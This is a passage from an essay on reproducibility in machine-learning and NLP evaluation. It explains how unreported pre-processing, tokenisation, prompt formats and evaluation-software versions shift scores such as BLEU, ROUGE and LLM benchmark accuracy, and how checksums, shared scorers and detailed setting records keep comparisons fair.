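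Researchers can also detect omissions by rebuilding a paper's dataset from its description and checking whether it matches the original. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review that did this for 28 studies that used MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records, to predict deaths. In more than half of them, the rebuilt set of patients was more than 25% larger or smaller than the reported one, because the papers had not clearly explained which patients to include.

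For recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, *DataRec* (2024) found that only 63 of 179 uses of a dataset (35%) explicitly referenced the original source. Reusing another team's processed copy can make an experiment easier to repeat, but the copy doesn't show how that team filtered the data. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic survey of these practices across the different domains of recommender research.

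For language models, prompt wording is part of the preparation. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 70% of papers gave their prompts word for word, which is better than the other surveys might suggest. Only 16% gave the exact model version, and 44% described different prompts and reported how each performed.

### Surveys that count code, settings or failed reproductions

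Moutselos and Maglogiannis cite an audit of 160 computational pathology studies from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 41 had released code, 20 had released trained weights, and 16 had tested their algorithm on an independent group of patients. These counts don't show how many studies reported their pre-processing, since a paper may describe it in full without releasing code, or release code and still leave some of it out. *A Link is not Enough* describes a study of 601 computer science papers with the same limitation. Its researchers confirmed that 402 papers had source code behind them, but did not examine the data.

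Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how papers that evaluate language models report run settings. They identified 18,574 such papers and obtained the full text of 4,757, of which 18.4% gave the test date. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Leaving out these details can matter as much as leaving out a text-cleaning step, but these figures don't measure how often papers omit such steps.

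In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the test software, the model settings, the cost and the failures. Four papers on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. Eight papers on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, averaged 0.38. Only the benchmark item covers pre-processing, because it includes which tasks the researchers used. The scores are also rough, since one person scored all twelve papers and the rules were strict.

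*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected 549 scores that other researchers had tried to reproduce under the same conditions. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, and 77 of the remaining 513 scores (15%) matched the original exactly. About three-fifths of the differences were larger than 1%, and a quarter were larger than 5%. An unreported pre-processing step can cause such a difference, but so can a different random seed or a software update. The review searched for papers with "reproduction" or "replication" in their titles, so its sample may favour experiments that somebody already had reason to doubt.

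These surveys show that missing details are common in several quite different fields, though none gives a general rate of omission. They also show that counting how many papers release code is a poor substitute for checking the data preparation itself.

### Researchers do choose methods by their scores

Papers should report their pre-processing choices because these choices can change a score by as much as the gap between two methods. Researchers use scores to decide which method is better, and readers can't correct for steps they don't know about.

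Researchers in translation and summarisation rely on scores. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that every paper introducing a summarisation model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. Marie and colleagues found BLEU scores in 98.8% of translation papers. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% of papers used neither another metric nor a human evaluation to support their BLEU scores.

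BLEU can be a bad judge of translation quality. For Japanese–English at the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system, while human judges and a character-based metric ranked Tohoku's system first. This is a good reason to use other metrics as well, but as long as researchers choose by BLEU, anything that shifts BLEU scores can change what they choose.

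### Preparation can be worth as much as a new method

Marie and colleagues processed the outputs of two systems from the 2020 conference, along with the references, in several common ways. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Processing | Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Japanese–English | Volctrans, Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Lowercased | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation normalised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
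| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation normalised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same with more aggressive tokenisation | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The Volctrans score varies by 2.9 points, while the five highest-scoring Chinese–English systems at the conference were within 1 point of each other. For Japanese–English, NiuTrans scored 26.6 with no processing. If Tohoku's team had copied that score and tokenised its own output and references, it would have reported a 0.1-point lead, even though its system was 1.1 points behind when both were scored without processing.

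Choices in preparing the training data can matter even more. Marie and colleagues trained translation systems on the same texts but varied the maximum length of the sentence pairs they kept. With a limit of 120 tokens, the English–German system scored 30.9 BLEU. Limits of 100, 80 and 60 tokens gave 30.8, 29.8 and 26.6. Each score comes from a single training run, so the difference of 0.1 is too small to interpret, but the 4.3-point drop between the 120- and 60-token limits is unlikely to be chance. Marie and colleagues say this filter is so common that papers rarely describe it.

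Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, found similar effects in text simplification (rewriting text in plainer language). One model's output scored between 80.3 and 88.6 BLEU, depending on whether they undid the tokenisation and whether they deleted the markers for unknown words. The two models in the paper they were reproducing differed by only 3 points. On SARI, a metric that also takes the original text into account, the four versions of this output differed by less than half a point. Retraining one of the original models with other random seeds moved its BLEU score by about 5 points, so describing the pre-processing would not have been enough to make the comparison between the two models reliable.

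For prompted models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an extreme case in which changing the instruction's position relative to the input shifted accuracy by up to 47 points. No change of model in the experiment had as large an effect.

Many pre-processing choices matter much less. Lowercasing usually changed the accuracy of the news and review classifiers by about a percentage point or less, and a leak through the scaling step had almost no effect on large tables. Small choices can therefore change measured accuracy, but they don't always. That possibility seems to be enough reason to report them, because researchers seldom know which steps are harmless before trying the alternatives, and listing every step takes very little effort.

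The effect of pre-processing doesn't always cancel out when every method in a table goes through the same pipeline. The forecasting models Informer and PatchTST shared their pipelines, and adding differencing still reversed their order. If a table includes copied scores, those scores come from someone else's pipeline, so the methods don't all share one.

Two teams using different test programs could report identical settings and still have different pipelines. According to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of recommender research, the test programs Elliot, RecBole and Cornac can give significantly different results for the same algorithm even when their settings match. Their defaults differ, for example, in which ratings count as a recommendation worth making.

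### Readers can't undo an unknown step

Even readers who know which pre-processing step was used can't correct a score by subtracting the step's effect, because the effect varies between systems. Normalising punctuation added 1.2 points to the Volctrans score and nothing to Tohoku's. Readers need the outputs to work out the corrected score. A published description of the pre-processing still lets them see whether two scores are comparable and what to run if they aren't.

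Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports with scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, and still couldn't decide which score to cite. The reports had used different software to run the model, and the official version of that software had changed in the meantime.

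Released code rarely makes a written description unnecessary. Code records the order and settings of the steps more exactly than prose usually does, and a repository that holds the raw data, every script and the software versions may be all that a determined reader needs. But few repositories are that complete. In the study of 601 papers, the code built without problems for only 130.

Popović and colleagues chose their repository because it was unusually good, but it held the processed data without the original texts or the scripts that had processed them. The original paper mentioned a special treatment of names, but the repository had no script for it. One of their two teams never managed to install all the old software. When both teams ran the original scoring script on the original team's saved output, one got the published score of 84.51 BLEU and the other got 85.60. Popović and colleagues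 attributed this to different software versions and computing environments.

Even someone who reads the code carefully can miss a step. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing text about cited papers, replaced one ROUGE program with another, and its scores rose by about 3 points. The second program applies stemming by default and the first does not, so a script that calls either one may contain no line about stemming.

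Public weights don't solve the problem either. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) tried to reproduce the published scores of existing models and came within 0.5 ROUGE points only once. Belz and colleagues describe another test, in which a master's student had up to eight hours for each of ten papers with available code or data and could ask the original researchers for help. Of 120 scores, 60 came out the same, 34 came out different and 26 runs failed. The 50% that matched is much higher than the 15% in the wider review, so sharing material evidently helps, but most readers of a results table won't spend eight hours checking each row.

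Lack of space is a weaker excuse. The Twitter review found some studies where word limits had left little room for the method, but others had put the details in an online repository. The main choices often fit in one sentence, such as "We lowercased outputs and references, removed punctuation, converted number words to digits and counted empty outputs as errors." The full list of settings can go in an appendix.

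### Findings that should survive different preparation

Another objection is that pre-processing choices shouldn't matter. If a method is really better, it should stay better when another team cleans the text differently, and a result that depends on how hyphens are treated has little value. Belz and colleagues express a related worry, that results which change so easily may not generalise.

This is a good reason to test several pipelines on purpose. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested a fixed set of prompt variants and found that its qualitative conclusions held across them, but the sizes of the effects changed. Its readers therefore know which claims to rely on, and for which prompt changes. It recommends publishing the prompt template, the rule for scoring replies, and how much accuracy varied across the prompts.

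Conflicting results are hard to explain when papers leave out their pipelines. Suppose one team finds that method A beats method B, and another finds the opposite. If both have published their pipelines, a third team can swap the steps one at a time to find which one reverses the result, much as Kabbach and colleagues did with the dependency parser. If neither has, nobody can tell whether the finding depends on the pre-processing or the second team made a mistake in its code. Agreement between the two teams is also hard to interpret, because they may have used the same pipeline without knowing it.

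Leaving these choices out also makes it easier to pick a favourable pipeline. *A Link is not Enough* argues that researchers should disclose every step between the raw data and the experiment, partly to discourage them from tuning the data to suit an algorithm. Disclosure only partly achieves this, because a researcher can try sixteen pipelines, describe the best one accurately and never mention the other fifteen. Papers should also state how many pipelines the researchers tried and how they chose between them.

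### Rerunning an older method instead of copying its score

If an older paper leaves out its pre-processing, a reader can start by asking the people who wrote it. This worked for the WordNet experiments, but it often doesn't. *NLP Community Perspectives on Replicability* (Mieskes, Fort and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 225 researchers in language processing, 40% of whom had tried to contact the original team about a reproduction. About 30% of the reported outcomes were helpful answers and 24% were no answer. In another 13%, the person had left the laboratory or the email bounced.

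When a paper's pre-processing choices can't be recovered, a researcher can run the older method on their own pipeline and compare the new method with that result. Marie and colleagues recommend this over copying the published score. Rerunning the older method removes the unknown differences in preparation and produces the outputs needed for a paired significance test, which can't be run on a copied score alone.

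Leaving out these details can make a paper considerably more work to reproduce. Moutselos and Maglogiannis found three details of their detector's training that the original paper had left open, such as how much of an image patch must be damaged before it counts as an example of damage. They trained models for every reading instead of picking one. Three unclear details with two readings each would mean training eight models, or 24 with three random seeds.

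Old software may force further changes. Popović and colleagues advise against using the toolkit behind the original simplification models because nobody maintains it anymore. They also trained a newer type of model with two versions of another toolkit, and the average BLEU score was 85.7 with the old version and 91.2 with the new one. Random seeds may explain some of that gap. Still, a baseline rebuilt in current software may be noticeably stronger or weaker than the original.

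Rerunning an older method may favour the new method it is compared with, because reproduced scores are worse than the originals more often than they are better. In the review by Belz and colleagues, 258 of the 436 reproduced scores that differed from the original (59%) were worse. Researchers also have more reason to spend time improving their own method than somebody else's. In a fair comparison, they put the same effort into tuning both methods and report the older method's published score next to the rerun one, so that readers can see any shortfall.

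The older method may also need its own pre-processing, as Informer needed differencing. Marie and colleagues make an exception for methods that require particular pre-processing. In such cases it makes sense to run the older method twice, once on the new pipeline and once with whatever pre-processing its paper describes.

Sometimes researchers can't rerun an old test. Companies that offer models online can change the model behind a name without notice, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, so a test from last year may have used a model that no longer exists. When copying an old score is unavoidable, Marie and colleagues accept it only if the new scores are calculated in exactly the same way, with a tool that guarantees it. A researcher who can't meet that condition can still mention the old score in the text, but shouldn't put it in the same table column as the new ones.

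## How to keep the data the same across comparisons

Rerunning an older method makes a comparison fair only if both methods get the same data. Two programs can read the same file and still get different items, texts or reference answers, often without an error message. Each step below prevents a particular mistake, in order from the raw file to the published score.

1. Fix the raw data. Write down the version of every file and its checksum, a code that a program computes from the file's contents. With a common method called SHA-256, the checksum of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so a single changed letter shows up. This catches a team that has downloaded a corrected or shortened release without noticing.
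2. Give every item a permanent identifier before removing or reordering anything. Row numbers change when someone deletes a row higher up, and a later comparison may then pair one model's answer with another model's question.
3. Split the data before fitting anything, and keep related items, such as duplicates or rows from one patient, on the same side. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising test items it has partly seen.
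4. Fit every transformation on the training data only, then apply it unchanged to the rest. Splitting first doesn't guarantee this, because a script can split the data correctly and then calculate a mean over all of it.
5. Prepare the data for all methods with one piece of code, up to the point where the methods have to differ. Two scripts that both "lowercase and tokenise" may treat hyphens differently.
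6. Save the exact input that each model received, including the token numbers, and compare the inputs. This reveals changes that are hard to see in the code, such as a library's default setting or a limit that cuts off long texts.
7. Check that the scorer counted the same items for every method, by comparing identifiers as well as totals. If one model crashes on item 12 and another on item 40, both have 99 answers out of 100, but to different questions.
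8. Leave the references untouched. The scoring program should receive them in their original form and apply the same normalisation to them and the outputs. Post suggests keeping references away from users altogether, which would have prevented the half-point error in Post's own workflow.
9. Publish a record of the settings, so that others can repeat these checks.

### A mismatch hidden by matching item numbers

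In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a common file format for test results. As a trial, they ran three language models on 14 tests from Stanford's HELM program and compared each answer's score with the official one.

The Entity-Matching test uses pairs of product listings. The official run and the new run each had 1,000 items, with the same item numbers. But when Batzner and colleagues computed a checksum for each item from its prompt and correct answer, no checksum appeared in both runs, so the two runs had no questions in common.

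The cause was a change in pandas, a widely used library for handling tables. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs, draws 1,000 rows using a fixed random seed, and then numbers them. Suppose the table has the rows A, B, C and D, and the seed selects the second and fourth, so the test consists of B and D. If a newer version of pandas puts the rows in the order B, A, D, C, the same seed selects A and C, but HELM still numbers them 1 and 2.

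Running HELM with software versions from the time of the official run produced the same items as that run, while current versions produced different ones. A checksum of the raw files would not have revealed the difference, because both runs started from the same files. Researchers therefore also need checksums of the finished items.

Counting the items in two test sets is sometimes enough to tell them apart. The counts differ between the test sets of the frame-semantic parsers SEMAFOR and OPEN-SESAME, and between the two versions of the 2014 English–German translation test.

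To check whether two models received identical text, a team has to compute each item's checksum from the exact text. A checksum for finding duplicates can ignore small differences. To find duplicates in FrameNet, Kabbach and colleagues lowercased each sentence, removed the spaces, and combined the result with the frame-evoking word and its position. Of the 982 annotated sentences in the older test set, 107 were duplicates, which left 875. But this checksum stays the same if someone changes the capitalization or spacing, so it can't confirm that two models received identical text.

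### A sample record

The record below is for an invented comparison of two classifiers, A and B, that sort reviews by topic. It fits on half a page, and the program that runs the test can generate most of it.

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Raw data | reviews.csv, version 1.2, SHA-256 begins 9f3a61c2 |
| Items | 10,240 read, 240 exact duplicates removed, 10,000 kept |
| Split | 8,000 training, 1,000 development, 1,000 test; all reviews by one author on the same side |
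| Steps, in order | expand contractions, lowercase, remove rare words |
| Fitted on training data only | list of rare words (fewer than 3 occurrences) |
| Code | commit a41e7d0, with a file listing all library versions |
| Test input | A: 187,955 tokens; B: 212,408 tokens |
| Texts cut off at the length limit | A: 12; B: 31 |
| Items scored | the same 1,000 for both, checked by identifier |
| Scoring | accuracy, references unchanged, empty outputs count as errors |
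| Pipelines tried | 4 for each classifier, chosen on development data |

The row on texts cut off at the limit is easy to leave out, but it shows that B received 31 reviews without their endings, which could explain a small part of any difference in accuracy.

The format from Batzner and colleagues does something similar for language models. A record can point to a file of individual answers and give that file's checksum and number of rows. Unknown settings are left blank instead of being filled with an assumed default. This matters because many published results lack basic details. In their collection of results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, 98% of results omit which service ran the model. On average, 23% of results include the temperature, with each of the 31 source formats weighted equally.

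*AfriSwitch* lists its six general normalisation rules in the order they run, from deleting noise markers to lowercasing. It states that every rule applies equally to output and reference, and that an optional step in which a language model corrects the transcripts was switched off. This is more detail than most papers give, although the rules for each language are unreleased.

### Checklists for authors

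Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) turned advice like this into checklists in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*. Their minimum requirements include documenting the pre-processing, describing any changes to a published dataset, and releasing the model's predictions along with the scoring scripts. They also want authors to name the exact scoring script, with its version and parameters, and to report how many settings they tried for each model.

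Conference checklists include similar questions. In 2025, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, asked authors whether they had reported the implementation and settings of any packages used for pre-processing, normalisation or evaluation. The checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covered data splits and how authors chose their settings. Its guidance on releasing code mentioned access to both raw and pre-processed data. Authors fill in these checklists themselves, so they can still answer "yes" when they have left out a step that they didn't think of as pre-processing.

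### Scoring programs that settle the details

Researchers who work on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, dealt with this problem early. They compute F1 by comparing a parser's phrases with the correct ones, and the score depends on choices such as whether to count punctuation. The scoring program evalb comes with a settings file that specifies these choices. For instance, it excludes punctuation and the top node of the tree, and it treats the labels for adverb phrases and particles as equivalent.

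Post credits evalb with making almost thirty years of parsing scores comparable. This is Post's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because everyone used the same program with the same settings. Using the same program doesn't ensure that the parsers received the same input, however.

Post wrote SacreBLEU to do the same for translation. A user gives it untokenised translations, and it downloads the references, tokenises both texts and prints a version string, a line of short codes for the settings. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means that the scorer kept capitals, and `tok.13a` means that it used the official conference tokenisation. The string also gives the language pair (English–German), the number of references (one), the type of smoothing (which deals with sequence lengths that have no matches), the program's version and the test set, here the shorter 2014 one (the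 longer one is "wmt14/full"). A reader can compare two strings in seconds. But the string doesn't show what the user did to the translations beforehand, so a team that lowercased its output first would get a normal-looking string and a lower score.

At least a sixth of the translation papers from 2019 and 2020 that Marie and colleagues surveyed did not use SacreBLEU.

Kabbach and colleagues' toolkit PYFN works at an earlier stage, converting FrameNet's files into the formats that different parsers need, using the same code for each. They released a converter rather than one fixed, prepared dataset so that other researchers can swap the grammar tools and keep everything else the same. Each of their experiments has a number and its own instructions, so researchers can rerun a single row of a results table.

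*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) applies the same light pre-processing to 101 tabular datasets and splits each one with a fixed random seed. Its leaderboard keeps a public history of every change. Duplicate datasets are removed by comparing names, which can miss a copy under another name. Comparing checksums of the contents would catch exact copies.

### Test programs for language models

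EleutherAI's harness is still under active development, and its documentation, *LM Evaluation Harness*, lists published prompts, version numbers and shareable settings files among the tool's features. Users can also change a test's prompt format when they start a run, so the test's name alone doesn't identify the prompt.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, is an example of careful use of the harness. It gives the random seed and the versions of two main libraries. It also says the team avoided vLLM, a program for running models, because the harness's developers warn that it can change scores and the team found the same.

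A standard for testing language models fixes many settings that a test program lets users choose. One such standard, *OLMES* (2024), argues that a model's score on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, generally can't be interpreted when reported alone, because too many details are missing. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which uses OLMES, the standard fixes the prompt format, the examples in the prompt and the way of adjusting probabilities, among other details.

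Some of the best evidence on how much a shared program helps comes from Batzner and colleagues, who compared their own reruns with the official runs for each model on each test. They could match the items in 39 of the 42 comparisons, and the other three all involved Entity-Matching. A shared program therefore usually delivered the same questions.

The new run didn't always reproduce the official scores. On a test of reasoning in ordinary language, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and scored zero, because each one began with a line break and the test's settings cut off answers at the first line break. In the new run, Pythia's answers were not empty, and some were right. The official run had probably used an online host, while the new one used a local program. The line breaks could be seen in the saved answers, but not by comparing the prompts.

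On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed. That sounds like a fault, but HELM's settings for this test include random sampling. If a model has probability p of getting a question right in any one run, two independent runs give the same score with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.04, this is 92.3%. The real runs differed slightly, since the official files had one answer per question and the new files had five, but sampling could explain most of the disagreement.

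### One pipeline for all, or each method's own best

Ulmer and colleagues hold that models should receive the same kind of data across comparisons, because if only the model changes, the difference in score comes from the model. However, a shared pipeline may suit one method and severely reduce the accuracy of another. For example, the forecasting model Informer performed very poorly when its data was scaled but not differenced.

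The same conflict arises with language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* compares two ways of asking the ARC-Challenge questions. In one, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the complete answers. In the other, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 25%.

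| Model | Complete answers | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Neither format measures all five models fairly. On science questions, Falcon seems to do no better than guessing with letters, but it does much better than guessing with complete answers. Mistral leads Llama 2 by 6.6 points with complete answers and by 29.6 with letters.

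*2 OLMo 2 Furious* follows the OLMES standard's compromise of testing every model in both formats and keeping the higher score. This gives each model a format it can handle and the same number of attempts, but it also raises scores slightly by chance. The scores above have 95% margins of up to 2.9 points, so their standard errors are about 1.4. If both formats suited a model equally well and the errors were independent, keeping the higher score would add about 0.56 × 1.4 = 0.8 points. That is much smaller than the differences of 11 to 25 points for four of the models, but as large as the difference for Llama 2.

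Choosing each method's pipeline on development data keeps a lucky test score from deciding the choice. For a fair comparison, every method should have the same list of candidate pipelines, the same development data and the same number of training runs. Each method is then tested once, with the pipeline that scored best for it on the development data. If a new method comes with its own pre-processing step, the older methods should be tried with that step too. Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal effort, because a method's inventors know which settings are worth trying. Reporting the number of runs and the range of settings at least lets readers see a large imbalance.

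Even a harmless-looking shared step can prevent a method from using one of its built-in capabilities. Landsgesell and colleagues fill in missing numbers with the median for all models. XGBoost, one of the models they test, can handle missing values itself, so its users might get a different result if they left those values missing.

It seems best to report scores from both a shared pipeline and each method's own pipeline when the budget allows. Suppose method A scores 81% with the shared pipeline and 82% with its own, while method B scores 78% and 84%. Someone who wants the most accurate system and can prepare the data as B requires should choose B. Someone who has to use the data as they come may prefer A. If a paper reported only one pair of scores, it would mislead one of these readers.

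### Models with different tokenisers

Two language models with different tokenisers can't receive identical tokens, and forcing one model to use the other's tokeniser would usually make it useless. Researchers can still give both models the same raw text, the same questions in the same order and the same prompt examples, and score the answers in the same way. If the models need different chat templates, the words inside the templates should still be the same.

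A length limit set in tokens can give models different amounts of text. If a program cuts texts after 512 tokens, a model whose tokens average four characters receives 2,048 characters, and one whose tokens average five receives 2,560. The second model might answer more questions because it received more of the text. Setting the limit in characters, or using only texts that fit within the limit for both models, avoids this.

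Perplexity comparisons also require a shared unit. For each of two models, Batzner and colleagues calculate two figures from the same total loss on the same Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is twice as high as Llama 2's per token, but only 40% higher per word. Dividing the logarithm of a model's per-word perplexity by the logarithm of its per-token perplexity gives the number of tokens per word, which is about 1.05 for OPT and 1.28 for Llama 2. Llama 2 predicts this text better, but much of its lead per token comes from having shorter tokens.

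### Reporting several pipelines

Often a competent researcher might choose any of several pipelines, and no single one is best. A paper can then report the results for all of them. The researchers should list the pipelines before they see any test scores, because otherwise they can drop the ones whose scores they don't like.

Papers should report the difference between methods under each pipeline, with its margin of error, as well as each method's highest and lowest scores. The ranges alone can hide a consistent difference. Suppose method A scores 78, 80, 81 and 82 under four pipelines, and method B scores 77, 79, 80 and 81. The ranges mostly overlap, but A scores one point higher under every pipeline.

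This matters even more in unsupervised analysis, which looks for patterns such as topics in a collection of texts without correct answers to learn from. There are no development scores for choosing between pipelines. Denny and Spirling (2018) argue in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning* that political scientists' theories are usually too vague to settle the choice, and that advice from supervised work doesn't necessarily apply.

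The preText software prepares the same documents with 64 or 128 different pipelines by switching six or seven steps on and off, such as lowercasing, stemming and removing punctuation. For each pipeline, it measures the distance between every pair of documents and ranks the pairs. A pipeline gets a high score if its ranking differs greatly from the others, for example if it places two speeches among the least similar pairs when most pipelines place them among the most similar. Findings based on a high-scoring pipeline may not hold under the others. A regression then estimates which steps are responsible for the high scores.

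A low score means only that the pipeline gives results similar to the others. If every pipeline discards something important, such as word order, they can all give the same wrong answer. The researcher still has to repeat the actual analysis under several pipelines, since distances between documents only roughly predict a topic model's results.

### When the shared standard is wrong

A shared program gives all its users the same faults, as happened with Whisper's normaliser and the Indic scripts. The harness for language models has had such faults too. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists the corrections in version 0.4.12, released in May 2026, including one for GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. A pre-processing rule had damaged some of the answers by removing text in square brackets. If two options were the intervals [0, 1] and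 [1, 2], such a rule would leave both blank.

Another correction is to RACE, a reading test, where the program had kept a marker for the blank but dropped the body of the question. A third fixes the Arabic normalisation. Sutawika and colleagues don't say how much any of these faults changed the scores, and the GPQA rule affected only answers with brackets. But if every model had received the same damaged questions, the comparison would still have passed every check for equal treatment.

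Scores from before and after these corrections may not be comparable. Research teams can limit this problem by using one version of the data for a whole project. When they update, they can score a few older models on both versions to measure how much the results change. They can rescore saved outputs if the update affects only the scoring, but the models have to answer again if it changes the questions.

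Keeping the old results visible also helps. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, nobody can edit a record after it is accepted. A correction is added as a new record, and the old record gets a note pointing to the new one, so readers can still trace a conclusion that relied on the earlier score. Landsgesell and colleagues print the date of the results in their paper and keep the current ranking online.

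A second, independently written program can catch faults that would go unnoticed if everyone used the same one. The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU scores began because two programs gave different scores, which led people to look for the reason. With only one program, the lower scores would probably have seemed normal. Running a small sample of items through another program and investigating every difference takes little effort.
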